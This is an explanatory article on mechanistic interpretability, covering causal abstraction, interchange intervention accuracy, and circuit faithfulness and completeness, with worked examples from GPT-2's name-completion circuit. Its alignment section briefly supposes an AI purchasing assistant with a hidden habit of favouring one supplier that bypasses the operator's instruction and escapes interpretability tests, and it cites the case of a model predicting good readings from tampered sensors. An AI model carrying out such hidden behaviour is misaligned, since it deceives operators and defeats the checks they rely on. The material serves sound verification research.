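# Unexplained computation outside a high-level abstraction of a neural network

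## What an abstraction of a neural network is, and what can be left outside it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numbers that training has adjusted, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An abstraction of a network is a simpler description of how it gets from an input to an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks by examining their internal parts, build such descriptions to predict what a network will do, repair its errors and, in some proposals, check whether it is safe. But a description can be correct about every part of the network it covers and still leave out parts that affect the output.

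### The parts of a network

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

The numbers that training adjusts are the network's weights, and they stay the same whatever the input. The numbers that the network computes on the way from a particular input to its output are its activations. GPT-2 small does this work in 12 layers. It begins by turning each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer then computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after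 layer ℓ as the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

The formula omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation, for readability. The two terms in each bracket represent attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head working at the last word can bring in information from the earlier word "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a grid of weights, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by weights again. Because of the nonlinear function, two signals arriving together can have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

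After the last layer, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next.

Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how much altering a network changes its predictions. If P is the original distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution after the change, the divergence is the sum, over all tokens t, of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, but it can be above zero even when the most likely token stays the same. For example, if only two tokens were possible and their probabilities went from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues,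 2025) reports that some researchers prefer KL divergence because it covers the whole vocabulary, while others prefer to count correct answers because KL divergence can give too much weight to tokens unrelated to the task. The paper uses both measures.

### Intervening on a network

A network's activations show what it computed, but not which of those computations the output depended on. An experimenter can find that out with an intervention, which means pausing the network partway through a run, overwriting an activation and letting the run continue. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the basic kind of intervention as setting a value to a constant in place of the rule that normally determines it.

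Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. Zero is an arbitrary replacement. Later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a fixed offset, in which case zeroing it breaks things unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Such an average preserves the information that a head outputs some name, but not which name. The replacement can also be the component's value on one other input, which is called an interchange intervention when the experimenter uses it to test a mapping. Any claim that a component "does not matter" therefore depends on the value that replaced its output.

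### Three ways to describe what a network does

Researchers can describe a network by its features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept and that changes the output when an experimenter changes it. GPT-2 small, for example, might have a feature for "this name has occurred before". Individual neurons, the single entries in an MLP's inner vector, often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers mostly look for directions that run across many neurons. In this description, an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction and each α is its strength on the current input. Because the sum is approximate, it can leave out part of the activation.

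A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a given behaviour. The rest of the network is the circuit's complement. For the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit in which some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

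The same behaviour can be described more briefly, without mentioning attention heads, as a three-step procedure that lists the names in the sentence, drops any that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. This procedure becomes a high-level abstraction once someone writes it as a causal model (a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from others) and maps its variables onto parts of the network's internal state. The mapping makes the description testable. If an experimenter changes the part of the network that corresponds to "the repeated name", the network's output should change as the procedure predicts.

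### Harmless omissions and the other kind

Every abstraction leaves out some detail. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives four numbers and has to determine whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. The high-level model is a circuit of three logic gates. One checks whether the first pair are equal, one checks the second pair, and the last compares the two results. The network has two hidden layers with four units each. On the input 3, 3, 7, 5, the first hidden layer holds 0 and 0 for the first pair, and 2 and 0 for the second. The abstraction keeps only whether each pair is the same or different. It leaves out that the numbers in the second pair differ by two and that the larger one comes first, neither of which the task requires.

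More surprisingly, the four units of the second hidden layer correspond to no variable in the high-level model, even though everything that reaches the output passes through them. The last gate already represents their combined result, so the abstraction omits only how they compute it. This omission is harmless for questions about inputs and mapped variables, but not for every question, because an experimenter who overwrote one of these units directly could change the answer in a way that has no counterpart in the three gates. In a simpler example from an introduction to the subject by the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers, and one hidden unit may play no causal role at all.

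Suppose somebody adds one connection to the four-number network that flips the answer whenever the first number is exactly 1,000. The mapped units still hold the right results for the two pairs, and the three gates still give the right answer on nearly every input. But no gate represents the new computation, and omitting it causes trouble because it affects the output.

The same omission can be of different kinds, depending on the question. A head that slightly lowers the probability of "Mary" doesn't change which name is most likely, but it does change how confident the network is.

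### Where omitted computation can sit

Barez and colleagues list incompleteness first among the limitations of mechanistic analysis. A researcher may correctly identify an MLP that retrieves a fact about Paris without knowing whether it is sufficient or one of several mechanisms that jointly produce the answer. The other mechanisms can be in four kinds of places.

Some of the omitted computation may be in the reconstruction error, the difference between a true activation and the version rebuilt from features, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. The network's later layers use the true activation, including anything the features miss. If the features capture that a word is a name but not which of two names it is, the rebuilt vector can be very close to the original and still lack the information needed to choose between "Mary" and "John".

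Unexplained computation can also occur in a parallel or backup pathway. A parallel pathway produces the same answer alongside the known one, while a backup does little until the main pathway fails. In both cases, removing either pathway alone may leave the output unchanged, so the second is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts. They think parts are more likely to appear redundant when a researcher studies a narrow range of the network's inputs. Two parts with different jobs can behave the same way on one family of sentences.

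An abstraction can also leave out interactions between the parts it maps. Chen and colleagues distinguish the ways in which two components can feed a third. In an ADDER gate, their contributions add up, so measuring each one alone captures their combined effect. In an AND gate, the receiving component has its effect only when both are present. A researcher could map both senders and correctly describe what each one carries, but still leave out what they do together.

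The last place unexplained computation can be is in a mechanism that runs only on rare inputs, like the connection that responds only to the number 1,000. Sampling is a poor way to find these mechanisms. If one runs on one input in a million, a thousand random tests will miss it about 99.9 per cent of the time. This difficulty partly motivates the programme described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The programme aims to infer from the learned algorithm itself how often rare but unacceptable behaviour is likely to occur.

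These places overlap. A backup pathway may well run only on rare inputs, and an interaction may depend on a signal that the features do not reconstruct.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an account, or the part of the network it names, reproduces what the network does. Completeness means that no part of the unexplained remainder (everything the account does not map or describe) causally affects the behaviour in question.

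Wang and colleagues turned faithfulness and completeness into tests for circuits. Let F(M) be the performance of the whole network M on the task, and F(C) its performance after everything outside the circuit C has been ablated. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. It is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's parts, where K is removed from both the circuit and the whole network. If the circuit contains everything the network uses for the task, removing the same parts from both should affect their performance equally.

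Their example of a faithful but incomplete circuit comes from a network with two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, whose results an OR gate combines. A researcher who finds only C₁ can ablate everything else without changing performance, so C₁ is perfectly faithful. Now let K, the set of components to remove, be the whole of C₁. Removing K from the circuit leaves nothing, so the circuit fails, but removing K from the full network leaves C₂, which still does the task. The faithfulness test cannot reveal this because it ablates the rest of the network before measuring performance. A good score shows that the circuit is enough when its complement is ablated, but not what the complement does when it is running.

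Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that does the job, and a search for small, faithful circuits will tend to leave out the second pathway. Chen and colleagues derive in their gate model that the smallest maximally faithful circuit contains only one of each OR gate's incoming connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) makes the related point that many different circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, whereas a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

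"Completeness" also has a narrower technical use. Testing every set K is impractical for all but small circuits, because n parts have 2ⁿ subsets, so Chen and colleagues, among others, remove the circuit and measure how far performance falls. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) expresses this as a ratio, the probability of the right answer without the circuit divided by its probability in the intact network, with zero as the ideal. This test catches C₂, because performance would survive the loss of C₁. But it can miss an omitted input to an AND gate. Removing either input switches the gate off, so a circuit containing only one of the two can pass.

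### Targets that refer to the inside of a system

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Much of the work on it concerns behaviour. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, and *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) criticises it for not verifying the reasoning inside the model. An internal alignment target is a specification that covers a system's internal computation as well as its behaviour.

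A well-known proposal of this kind is "Just Retarget the Search", from the blog post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It assumes that a trained system will have an internal concept of something like what the user intends, and an internal search process, meaning a general procedure that looks for ways to reach whatever goal it receives. A later post, *the pointer resolution problem*, divides the plan into finding the concept, finding the search process, and rewiring the search so that the concept is its goal.

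A simple target of this kind would require the variable that drives the system's choices to represent the operator's instruction. For example, an operator asks a purchasing assistant for the cheapest supplier. Researchers find an internal variable that holds "cheapest", and when they overwrite it with "fastest delivery", the assistant picks the fastest supplier. The variable represents the instruction and the choice depends on it, so the target appears to be satisfied.

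But suppose that training has also left the assistant with a habit of favouring one supplier, and that this habit affects the choice directly, without passing through the goal variable. The assistant then follows the instruction when the offers are far apart, but picks the favoured supplier when they are close. The operator does not always get what she asked for, even though everything the researchers established about the goal variable remains true. The habit may not be visible in the assistant's behaviour either, since the favoured supplier will often be the cheapest anyway. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* deals with a similar but more worrying case. A model may predict good-looking sensor readings because things are going well, or because someone has tampered with the sensors to show false readings, and the predictions look alike even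 though different mechanisms produce them.

The target fails because it assumes that a single variable drives the system's choices. People want the goal variable to represent the instruction because they expect that whoever controls the variable controls the choice. That holds only if nothing else in the network influences the choice strongly enough to change it, which evidence about the goal variable alone can't establish. The habit could be in any of the four places: the part of an activation that the features fail to reconstruct, a parallel pathway, an interaction between the goal variable and some other mapped part, or a mechanism that runs only when two offers are nearly equal.

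## Theory: what causal abstraction guarantees about the parts it does not map

Every test of the purchasing assistant's goal variable missed its habit because the habit affected the choice by another route. The theory of causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to claims such as "this variable drives the choice", including how much they imply about the rest of the network. That depends on which interventions the claim covers, and researchers usually cover far fewer than the definition allows.

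### Cells, maps and the leftover cell

A network small enough to check by hand can illustrate most of the argument. It receives three bits, a, b and t. One hidden unit computes H1 = a AND b, another copies t as H2, and the output is H1 XOR H2. XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, so the output equals H1 when t is 0 and the opposite of H1 when t is 1. Suppose t is 1 on only one input in 10,000. Someone who has never seen such an input proposes a simpler model that has a single inner variable, V = a AND b, and outputs V. In the purchasing assistant example, V corresponds to the goal variable and t to the habit.

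In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define when a simpler model of this kind is an abstraction of a network. They start from an alignment, which sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping cells. Each high-level variable gets one cell, and a leftover cell, which may be empty, holds the network variables that correspond to nothing in the high-level model. The alignment also includes a function for each mapped cell that translates its activations into a value of the high-level variable. In the example, V's cell contains H1, and its function maps H1 = 1 to V = 1. The cells for a, b and the output contain only their counterparts in the network, and the leftover cell contains t and H2.

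This leftover cell makes up most of the unexplained remainder, but the translating functions also discard detail inside the mapped cells, such as the size of the difference between two numbers in the four-number network.

Every alignment consists of three operations, performed in order. Marginalization removes the leftover variables and connects their parents directly to their children. Variable merge combines the units in each cell into one variable. Value merge then combines values that the high-level model does not distinguish. The two merges do little in the XOR network because each of its mapped cells holds a single bit. If the network had spread a AND b over two units with readings like 0.9 and 0.2, variable merge would have treated the pair as one variable, and value merge would have reduced the pair's many possible readings to 0 and 1.

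Marginalization determines what happens to the parts of a network that the abstraction does not map. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. One hidden unit computes how far the first number exceeds the second (or zero if it doesn't), another computes how far the second exceeds the first, and a third adds the two numbers. The output is half the total of the three units. For 3 and 5, the units hold 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. If a researcher marginalizes the third unit, the output becomes half the sum of the first two units and the two raw inputs. A direct arrow from the inputs to the output replaces the unit in the description.

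Applying the same operation to H2 gives a model that takes t as one of its inputs and outputs V XOR t. The proposed model outputs only V, so it leaves out the arrow from t to the output as well as H2.

To check an alignment, a researcher intervenes on the network and translates the resulting state into the high-level model's terms. She then translates the intervention itself, performs it on the high-level model, and compares. The model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the two results agree for every intervention i that has a translation:

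τ(Low_i) = High_ω(i)

Low_i is the state of the network after the intervention, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. If a, b and t are all 0, setting H1 to 1 makes the network output 1. Setting V to 1 makes the high-level model output 1 too, so the outputs match. If t is 1 and a and b are still 0, the same interventions make the network output 0 and the model output 1. One such mismatch makes the abstraction inexact.

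### Interchange intervention accuracy and rare failures

An all-or-nothing verdict is of little use for trained networks, where some test nearly always fails. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the abstraction's prediction. For the XOR network and its one inner variable:

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ Network(b; H1 ← H1(s)) = Model(b; V ← V(s)) ]

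The sum runs over n pairs of inputs, each with a base b and a source s. The network runs on the base, except that H1 takes the value it has on the source. The model does the same with V. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. In the general definition, Geiger and colleagues take an expected value over a probability distribution on interventions, so an IIA always depends on how the tests are drawn.

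Suppose the base is a = 0, b = 1, t = 0 and the source is a = 1, b = 1, t = 0, so H1 is 0 on the base and 1 on the source. After the swap, the network outputs 1 XOR 0 = 1, as the model does. If the base has t = 1 instead, the network outputs 1 XOR 1 = 0, but the model still outputs 1. The source's value of t makes no difference because the swap copies only H1, so the test fails exactly when the base has t = 1.

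That happens once in 10,000 inputs, so the IIA is 99.99%. If a researcher runs 1,000 random tests, all of them will pass with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905. She would probably report an IIA of 100% and have no evidence that H2 exists.

Her 1,000 clean tests let her state with 95% confidence that the abstraction fails less than 0.3% of the time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. The real rate is one in 10,000, so her statement is correct, but it does not rule out the second route. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests, and with that many she would have a 95% chance of hitting t = 1 at least once and finding out. For a mechanism that runs on one input in a million, she would need about three million tests. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the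 same way as her tests, so it would no longer hold if the operator later used the network somewhere t = 1 is common.

Evaluators rarely fix n in advance. They check the results after 100 tests and again after 500, stop when the score seems good enough, or search for failures, and ordinary confidence intervals are not valid under any of these practices. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid in these cases. The evaluator declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and the reported number estimates the average score over those distributions. The method computes a confidence sequence, a running interval that covers the true average at every sample size at once with, say, 95% probability, so the evaluator can check the results as often as she likes and stop at any time.

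Asiaee's experiments illustrate how much the declared distribution matters. One abstraction of a small network that recognises handwritten digits keeps the 256 most variable of 512 units in a hidden layer. Each test swaps every retained unit's value, with some probability, for its value on another image. With a swap probability of 0.1, the estimated fidelity is 0.990, and 64 tests are enough to certify that the fidelity exceeds 0.90. A simpler bound that does not account for how little the scores vary requires 1,141 tests. Raising the swap probability to 0.5 lowers the same abstraction's estimated fidelity to 0.689.

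The method also lets an evaluator concentrate on suspected failures without distorting the average. She draws some tests from the declared distribution and the rest from one she chooses, then weights each result to correct for how much more often she drew it. Asiaee chooses the interventions this way but leaves the inputs random, which would not help with the XOR network, where failure depends only on the base input. The same weighting works for inputs, though. If the evaluator forces t = 1 in half the tests, ten tests will include a failure with probability above 99.9%, each failure gets a weight of about 0.0002, and the estimated failure rate still comes out near one in 10,000. But she has to know to force t, which the abstraction leaves out.

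Asiaee accepts a limit of this kind, saying that the method estimates a declared quantity but doesn't determine whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure. In the paper's GPT-2 results on the Mary and John sentences, for example, restoring the activations of 13 attention heads in a corrupted run recovers an estimated 97.2% of the network's preference for the right name. Restoring only three of those heads recovers 96.4%. The tight intervals around both estimates don't show what the other ten heads do when the network runs normally.

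### An accuracy of 100% with a route unexplained

A researcher who does find a failure can repair the high-level model by adding t as an input, with one arrow to the output, and changing the output to V XOR t. Every interchange test then passes for any base and source, so the IIA is exactly 100%.

In this network she has lost almost nothing, since H2 only copies t. But H2 could instead be the end of a long computation in which hundreds of units work out a complicated bit g from the raw input. The high-level output would then be V XOR g(a, b, t), and the IIA would still be exactly 100%. The high-level model is correct as long as it has the right value of g for each input, which a lookup table would provide. The units that compute g would all be in the leftover cell. The model now includes the second route and its output, but not how the network computes that output. If g is the purchasing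 assistant's preference for one supplier, she can't tell from the arrow whether the preference comes from a fact about price or from the supplier's name.

At the extreme, a model can put the entire network into an arrow like this. Such a model has no inner structure and is perfectly accurate, because its output is whatever the network outputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) calls this the trivial model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 and tested what each layer held. Their candidate models had one inner variable each, such as the first number alone, the sum of the first two, or the sum of all three. Up to layer 4, the models that kept the three numbers separate fitted well. By layer 11, only the full sum did. In the layers between, every partial sum had an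 intermediate IIA. The full-sum model is the trivial model for this task, and its score was the least informative. It scored 100% at every layer because a variable that already contains the answer mediates everything the input does to the output.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. If 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the abstraction might correctly describe most of what the network does, or it might be misleading throughout. Pîslar and colleagues proposed assigning different inputs to different high-level models, so that the combined model uses different inner variables for different inputs. Inputs that no candidate handles well go to the trivial model. They call the share of inputs assigned to models with real inner structure the strength of the hypothesis, and they trade it off against IIA.

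To find the assignment, they test every pair of inputs in both directions, which takes 999,000 interventions per candidate for the 1,000 addition problems. A greedy procedure then finds the largest group of inputs it can on which a candidate reaches the required IIA, removes that group, and repeats with the remaining inputs.

Their second task was to evaluate 64 short logical formulas such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). At layer 10, when they required an IIA of 100%, no single model covered more than about half of the formulas. One combination of two models covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they lowered the requirement to 80%, every model and combination covered all of the formulas. So an abstraction can reach 80% IIA on the whole set of inputs while being exact on half of them or fewer.

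For the XOR network, this method uses the simple model for inputs with t = 0 and the trivial model for the rest. The IIA is 100%, the strength is 99.99%, and the researcher has stated which inputs she can't explain. I think this is a better way to report a partial result than a single score, though the method takes too much computation to use on tasks with many possible inputs.

 The groups also need not follow any rule that a person could state, because the procedure picks inputs by how many tests they pass.

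### Exact on every input and wrong about the cause

Exactness over a set of inputs doesn't even guarantee that the abstraction identifies the right cause. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, X1 and X2. A hidden unit copies X1, the output copies the hidden unit, and X2 has no effect on the output. The only inputs under study are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal. A researcher proposes a chain of three variables, in which an input determines a middle variable, which determines the output. She maps the chain's input to X2, its middle variable to the hidden unit, and its output to the network's output.

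Her chain passes because it predicts the right values on both inputs, and overwriting the hidden unit with 0 or 1 changes the network and the chain in the same way. But the chain represents X2 as the cause of the output, when the real cause is X1, which maps to nothing. The mistake shows only on an input like (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and the chain predicts 0.

Adding the condition "this holds when X1 = X2" to the explanation corrects its predictions but not its account of the mechanism. Someone who tried to change the network's behaviour by editing whatever reads X2 would still be editing the wrong part. The conditional explanation is still useful as a description of typical behaviour, since networks often learn mechanisms that work only on the inputs they usually receive. The same problem can arise with any abstraction, because for any finite set of inputs on which it holds, one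 can build a network that follows it on that set and departs from it on one further input, much as the XOR network does when t is 1.

### When the map does the computing

So far each cell has held whole units. Trained networks usually spread a concept over many units, so researchers first change coordinates by applying an invertible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activations. They then swap some of the new coordinates for their values on another input and apply the inverse to get back to ordinary activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the network's output after a swap match the high-level model's prediction. The original version of the method uses a linear map, essentially a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

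Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction the notion becomes close to empty. If the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof concerns the version of abstraction that researchers test in practice, where every value they swap in is one that the network or the algorithm produces on some input. It needs five assumptions:

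- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some activation would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
- The network solves the task.

The XOR network doesn't qualify, because H1 is 0 for three of the four combinations of a and b, and the hidden layer doesn't distinguish them. Large language models come much closer to qualifying. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely loses no information about its input.

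Since the activation still identifies the input, the map can in principle recover the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in a coordinate. When a swap replaces the value of that coordinate, the inverse map can return an activation that yields the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, using the network's code for its inputs and its way of producing each answer. Because such a map may draw on every unit in the layer, it can also absorb an H2 that would otherwise have made tests fail, so a small leftover cell does not show that the explanation is complete.

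The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They compared the identity map, a linear map, and a non-linear map built from an invertible neural network. They first tested these on a three-layer network that had learned the same-or-different comparison of two pairs. As in earlier work, IIA with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which researchers might take as evidence about where the network stores the two comparisons. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The most complex map still exceeded 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

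They then tested Pythia, a family of language models available at many sizes and stages of training, on sentences like the Mary and John example. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. They tried models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. The non-linear map aligned the algorithm with all the models they tried. For randomly initialised models of every size, the IIA was 100%. The 410-million model began to get the task right around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every step, including step zero.

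These results have limits. The map in the proof depends on perfect knowledge of the network and the activations, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The experiments partly address this, since they tested the trained maps on held-out examples, but those examples had the same structure as the training examples. One algorithm, which only copied the first input into its inner variable, also fitted poorly, scoring near 50% with all three kinds of map. After further experiments, the researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of their trained map.

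A researcher can detect some of the empty alignments by running the network without swaps. The map and its inverse then cancel, and the network gives its ordinary output. An untrained network's ordinary output is wrong, so a researcher who also requires the abstraction to match unmodified behaviour would reject the abstraction. This check cannot detect empty alignments in a network that already solves the task, which is the case the theorem covers.

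The most common answer is to keep the map linear. This worked rather well in the Pythia experiments, where linear maps approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model and their IIA followed a trend similar to the model's own performance. But the restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. A linear analysis would leave any such concept in the remainder without anyone noticing. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. An earlier debate about probes, small models that researchers train to read a concept out of a network's activations, ran into the same trade-off and produced partial remedies, such as controlling for how much the probe could memorise. The most direct control here is to run the same search on an untrained copy of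 the network and report both scores. If the map does equally well on both, its score reflects the map rather than what the network learned.

### What exactness rules out in the remainder

Read literally, the definition of constructive abstraction requires that the leftover cell have no causal influence on any mapped variable. Suppose an experimenter sets H2 to 1 and intervenes on nothing else. No high-level variable corresponds to H2, so the rule for translating interventions maps this one to doing nothing. Exactness then requires that it change nothing the high-level model represents, including the output. The simple XOR model fails this requirement even if t is never 1 in use, because the experimenter can still set H2 to 1.

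That would be a kind of completeness, but it rules out too much. The three-gate model of the four-number network would also fail, because it leaves the second hidden layer unmapped. Geiger and colleagues avoid this in their worked example by allowing only interventions that don't set a leftover unit directly. The example has 81 inputs, with three possible objects in each of four positions, and they allow 81 ways of setting the input, 6,561 swaps that take one source input, and 531,441 that take two.

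Even with this limit, an exact abstraction guarantees that the leftover computation can't move the output away from the abstraction's prediction. This holds for every base input the abstraction covers, with mapped values taken from any source input it covers. The simple XOR model is therefore inexact if its inputs include one with t = 1, and a researcher who could run all the tests would discover this.

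The remainder may still contain any amount of computation that implements one of the high-level model's own arrows, like the units that compute g. It may also change how confident the network is, because the abstraction's output usually records only which answer scores highest. And it may include mechanisms that respond to values no ordinary input produces. Suppose the XOR network had a third unit that flips the output whenever H1 is neither 0 nor 1. Interchange interventions only ever set H1 to 0 or 1, so the unit would never act and the IIA wouldn't change. But ablating H1 by setting it to its average, which is 0.25 when a and b are random, would make the unit act. The backup heads that ablation experiments have found in GPT-2 small are a similar case.

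Some methods assume that the remainder is harmless. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say that alignment with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it. They propose comparing networks without first describing their algorithms. They generate variants of a network by altering components outside its circuit, and assume that these changes leave the interpretation the same. On the Mary and John sentences, the method separated the GPT-2 models from the Pythia models, with similarity averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The assumption is safe if the circuit is complete. But if a researcher took H1 alone as the circuit of the XOR network and altered H2, the resulting "variant" would give the opposite answer on every input.

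Interchange intervention training adjusts a network until it passes interchange tests. This constrains the mapped cells but leaves the rest of the network with the same freedom. Causal scrubbing tests more than IIA because it also replaces the activations an explanation treats as irrelevant with their values from other inputs. In the XOR network, this means swapping H2, which exposes the second route only when the other input has t = 1.

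## Ablation experiments: circuits that work while other pathways remain

Interchange tests overwrite the parts of a network that an abstraction maps. Ablation tests usually disable the rest to see whether the behaviour survives. It can survive even if the disabled parts were also producing it, as researchers found in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences.

### The circuit for the Mary and John sentences

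Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. They measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's score minus the repeated name's score, which averaged 3.56.

Wang and colleagues found the 26-head circuit by working backwards from the output. At each step they replaced what one head sent along chosen paths with what it sent on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the path mattered. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, copy the name to the output, and four earlier heads steer their attention away from the repeated name. Two other heads do the opposite of the name movers, lowering the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues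 speculate that these negative heads hedge the network's predictions, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

The researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any copying heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. The researchers added the eight heads with the largest effect to the circuit as backup name movers. In a normal run, only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two copy both names equally, one attends more to the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to track and copy the subjects of clauses. Studying the intact network would therefore not have identified all eight as substitutes.

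Ablating every head outside the circuit changed the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the network's performance. But Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs running normally in every test of the circuit. Removing any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the network unable to do the task. The 87% is therefore the performance of 26 heads together with all the MLPs, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what the MLPs contribute.

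### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the network

Fully checking their completeness criterion would require removing every possible subset K from both the circuit and the network. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, they instead searched in three ways for subsets whose removal would leave the circuit and the network with different logit differences. They drew subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads such as all the name movers, and built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to widen the gap. The first two searches found only small gaps. The greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the heads had in common.

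They ran the same tests on a naive circuit that omits the backup and negative heads. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a gap of 0.1 against 0.46. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads clearly showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the full network performed much better than the circuit after the same removals. The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps for both circuits. The worst gap therefore shows that a circuit is incomplete, but here it did not distinguish a circuit that includes the backup heads from one that omits them.

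### Removing the circuit and scoring what is left

The cheaper test, which removes the whole circuit once, also comes as a normalised score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it alongside faithfulness. Let m be a measure of performance such as the logit difference, M the full network, C the circuit, and ∅ the network with every node ablated. Then:

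faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

complement score = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a complement score of 0. A complement score of 0 means that the network without the circuit does no better than a network with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues call the complement score completeness, although lower is better. Chen and colleagues use "completeness" for a distance between the network without the circuit and the original network, where higher is better, so completeness scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

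Small examples show what the two scores can detect. Suppose two components, A and B, determine an output, and a researcher proposes the circuit {A}. In the first three rows of the table, both components have the value 1 on the task, and ablating either one sets it to 0.

| How the output depends on A and B | Faithfulness of {A} | Complement score of {A} |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 |
| A AND B | 0 | 0 |
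| A + B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A × B, where B is 1 on every task input | 1 | 0 |

The complement score reveals the omitted input to the OR gate but not the one to the AND gate. Faithfulness reveals only the omitted input to the AND gate, which is a good reason to report both scores.

Neither test reveals the omission in the last row. A is +1 or −1, depending on which of two answers is right, and performance is the output times the correct sign. B is 1 throughout, so replacing it with its average changes nothing, and the circuit {A} gets the full score. Removing A sets it to its average of 0, which makes the output 0 whatever B does. The circuit therefore also passes the subset criterion, because it performs as well as the network both with A and without it. Yet if B is 0 on other inputs, it switches the behaviour off there. In the purchasing assistant, A could encode the comparison between two suppliers'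 prices, while B is 1 for orders in English and 0 for all others. Tests on English orders would give a perfect score to an account that omits B.

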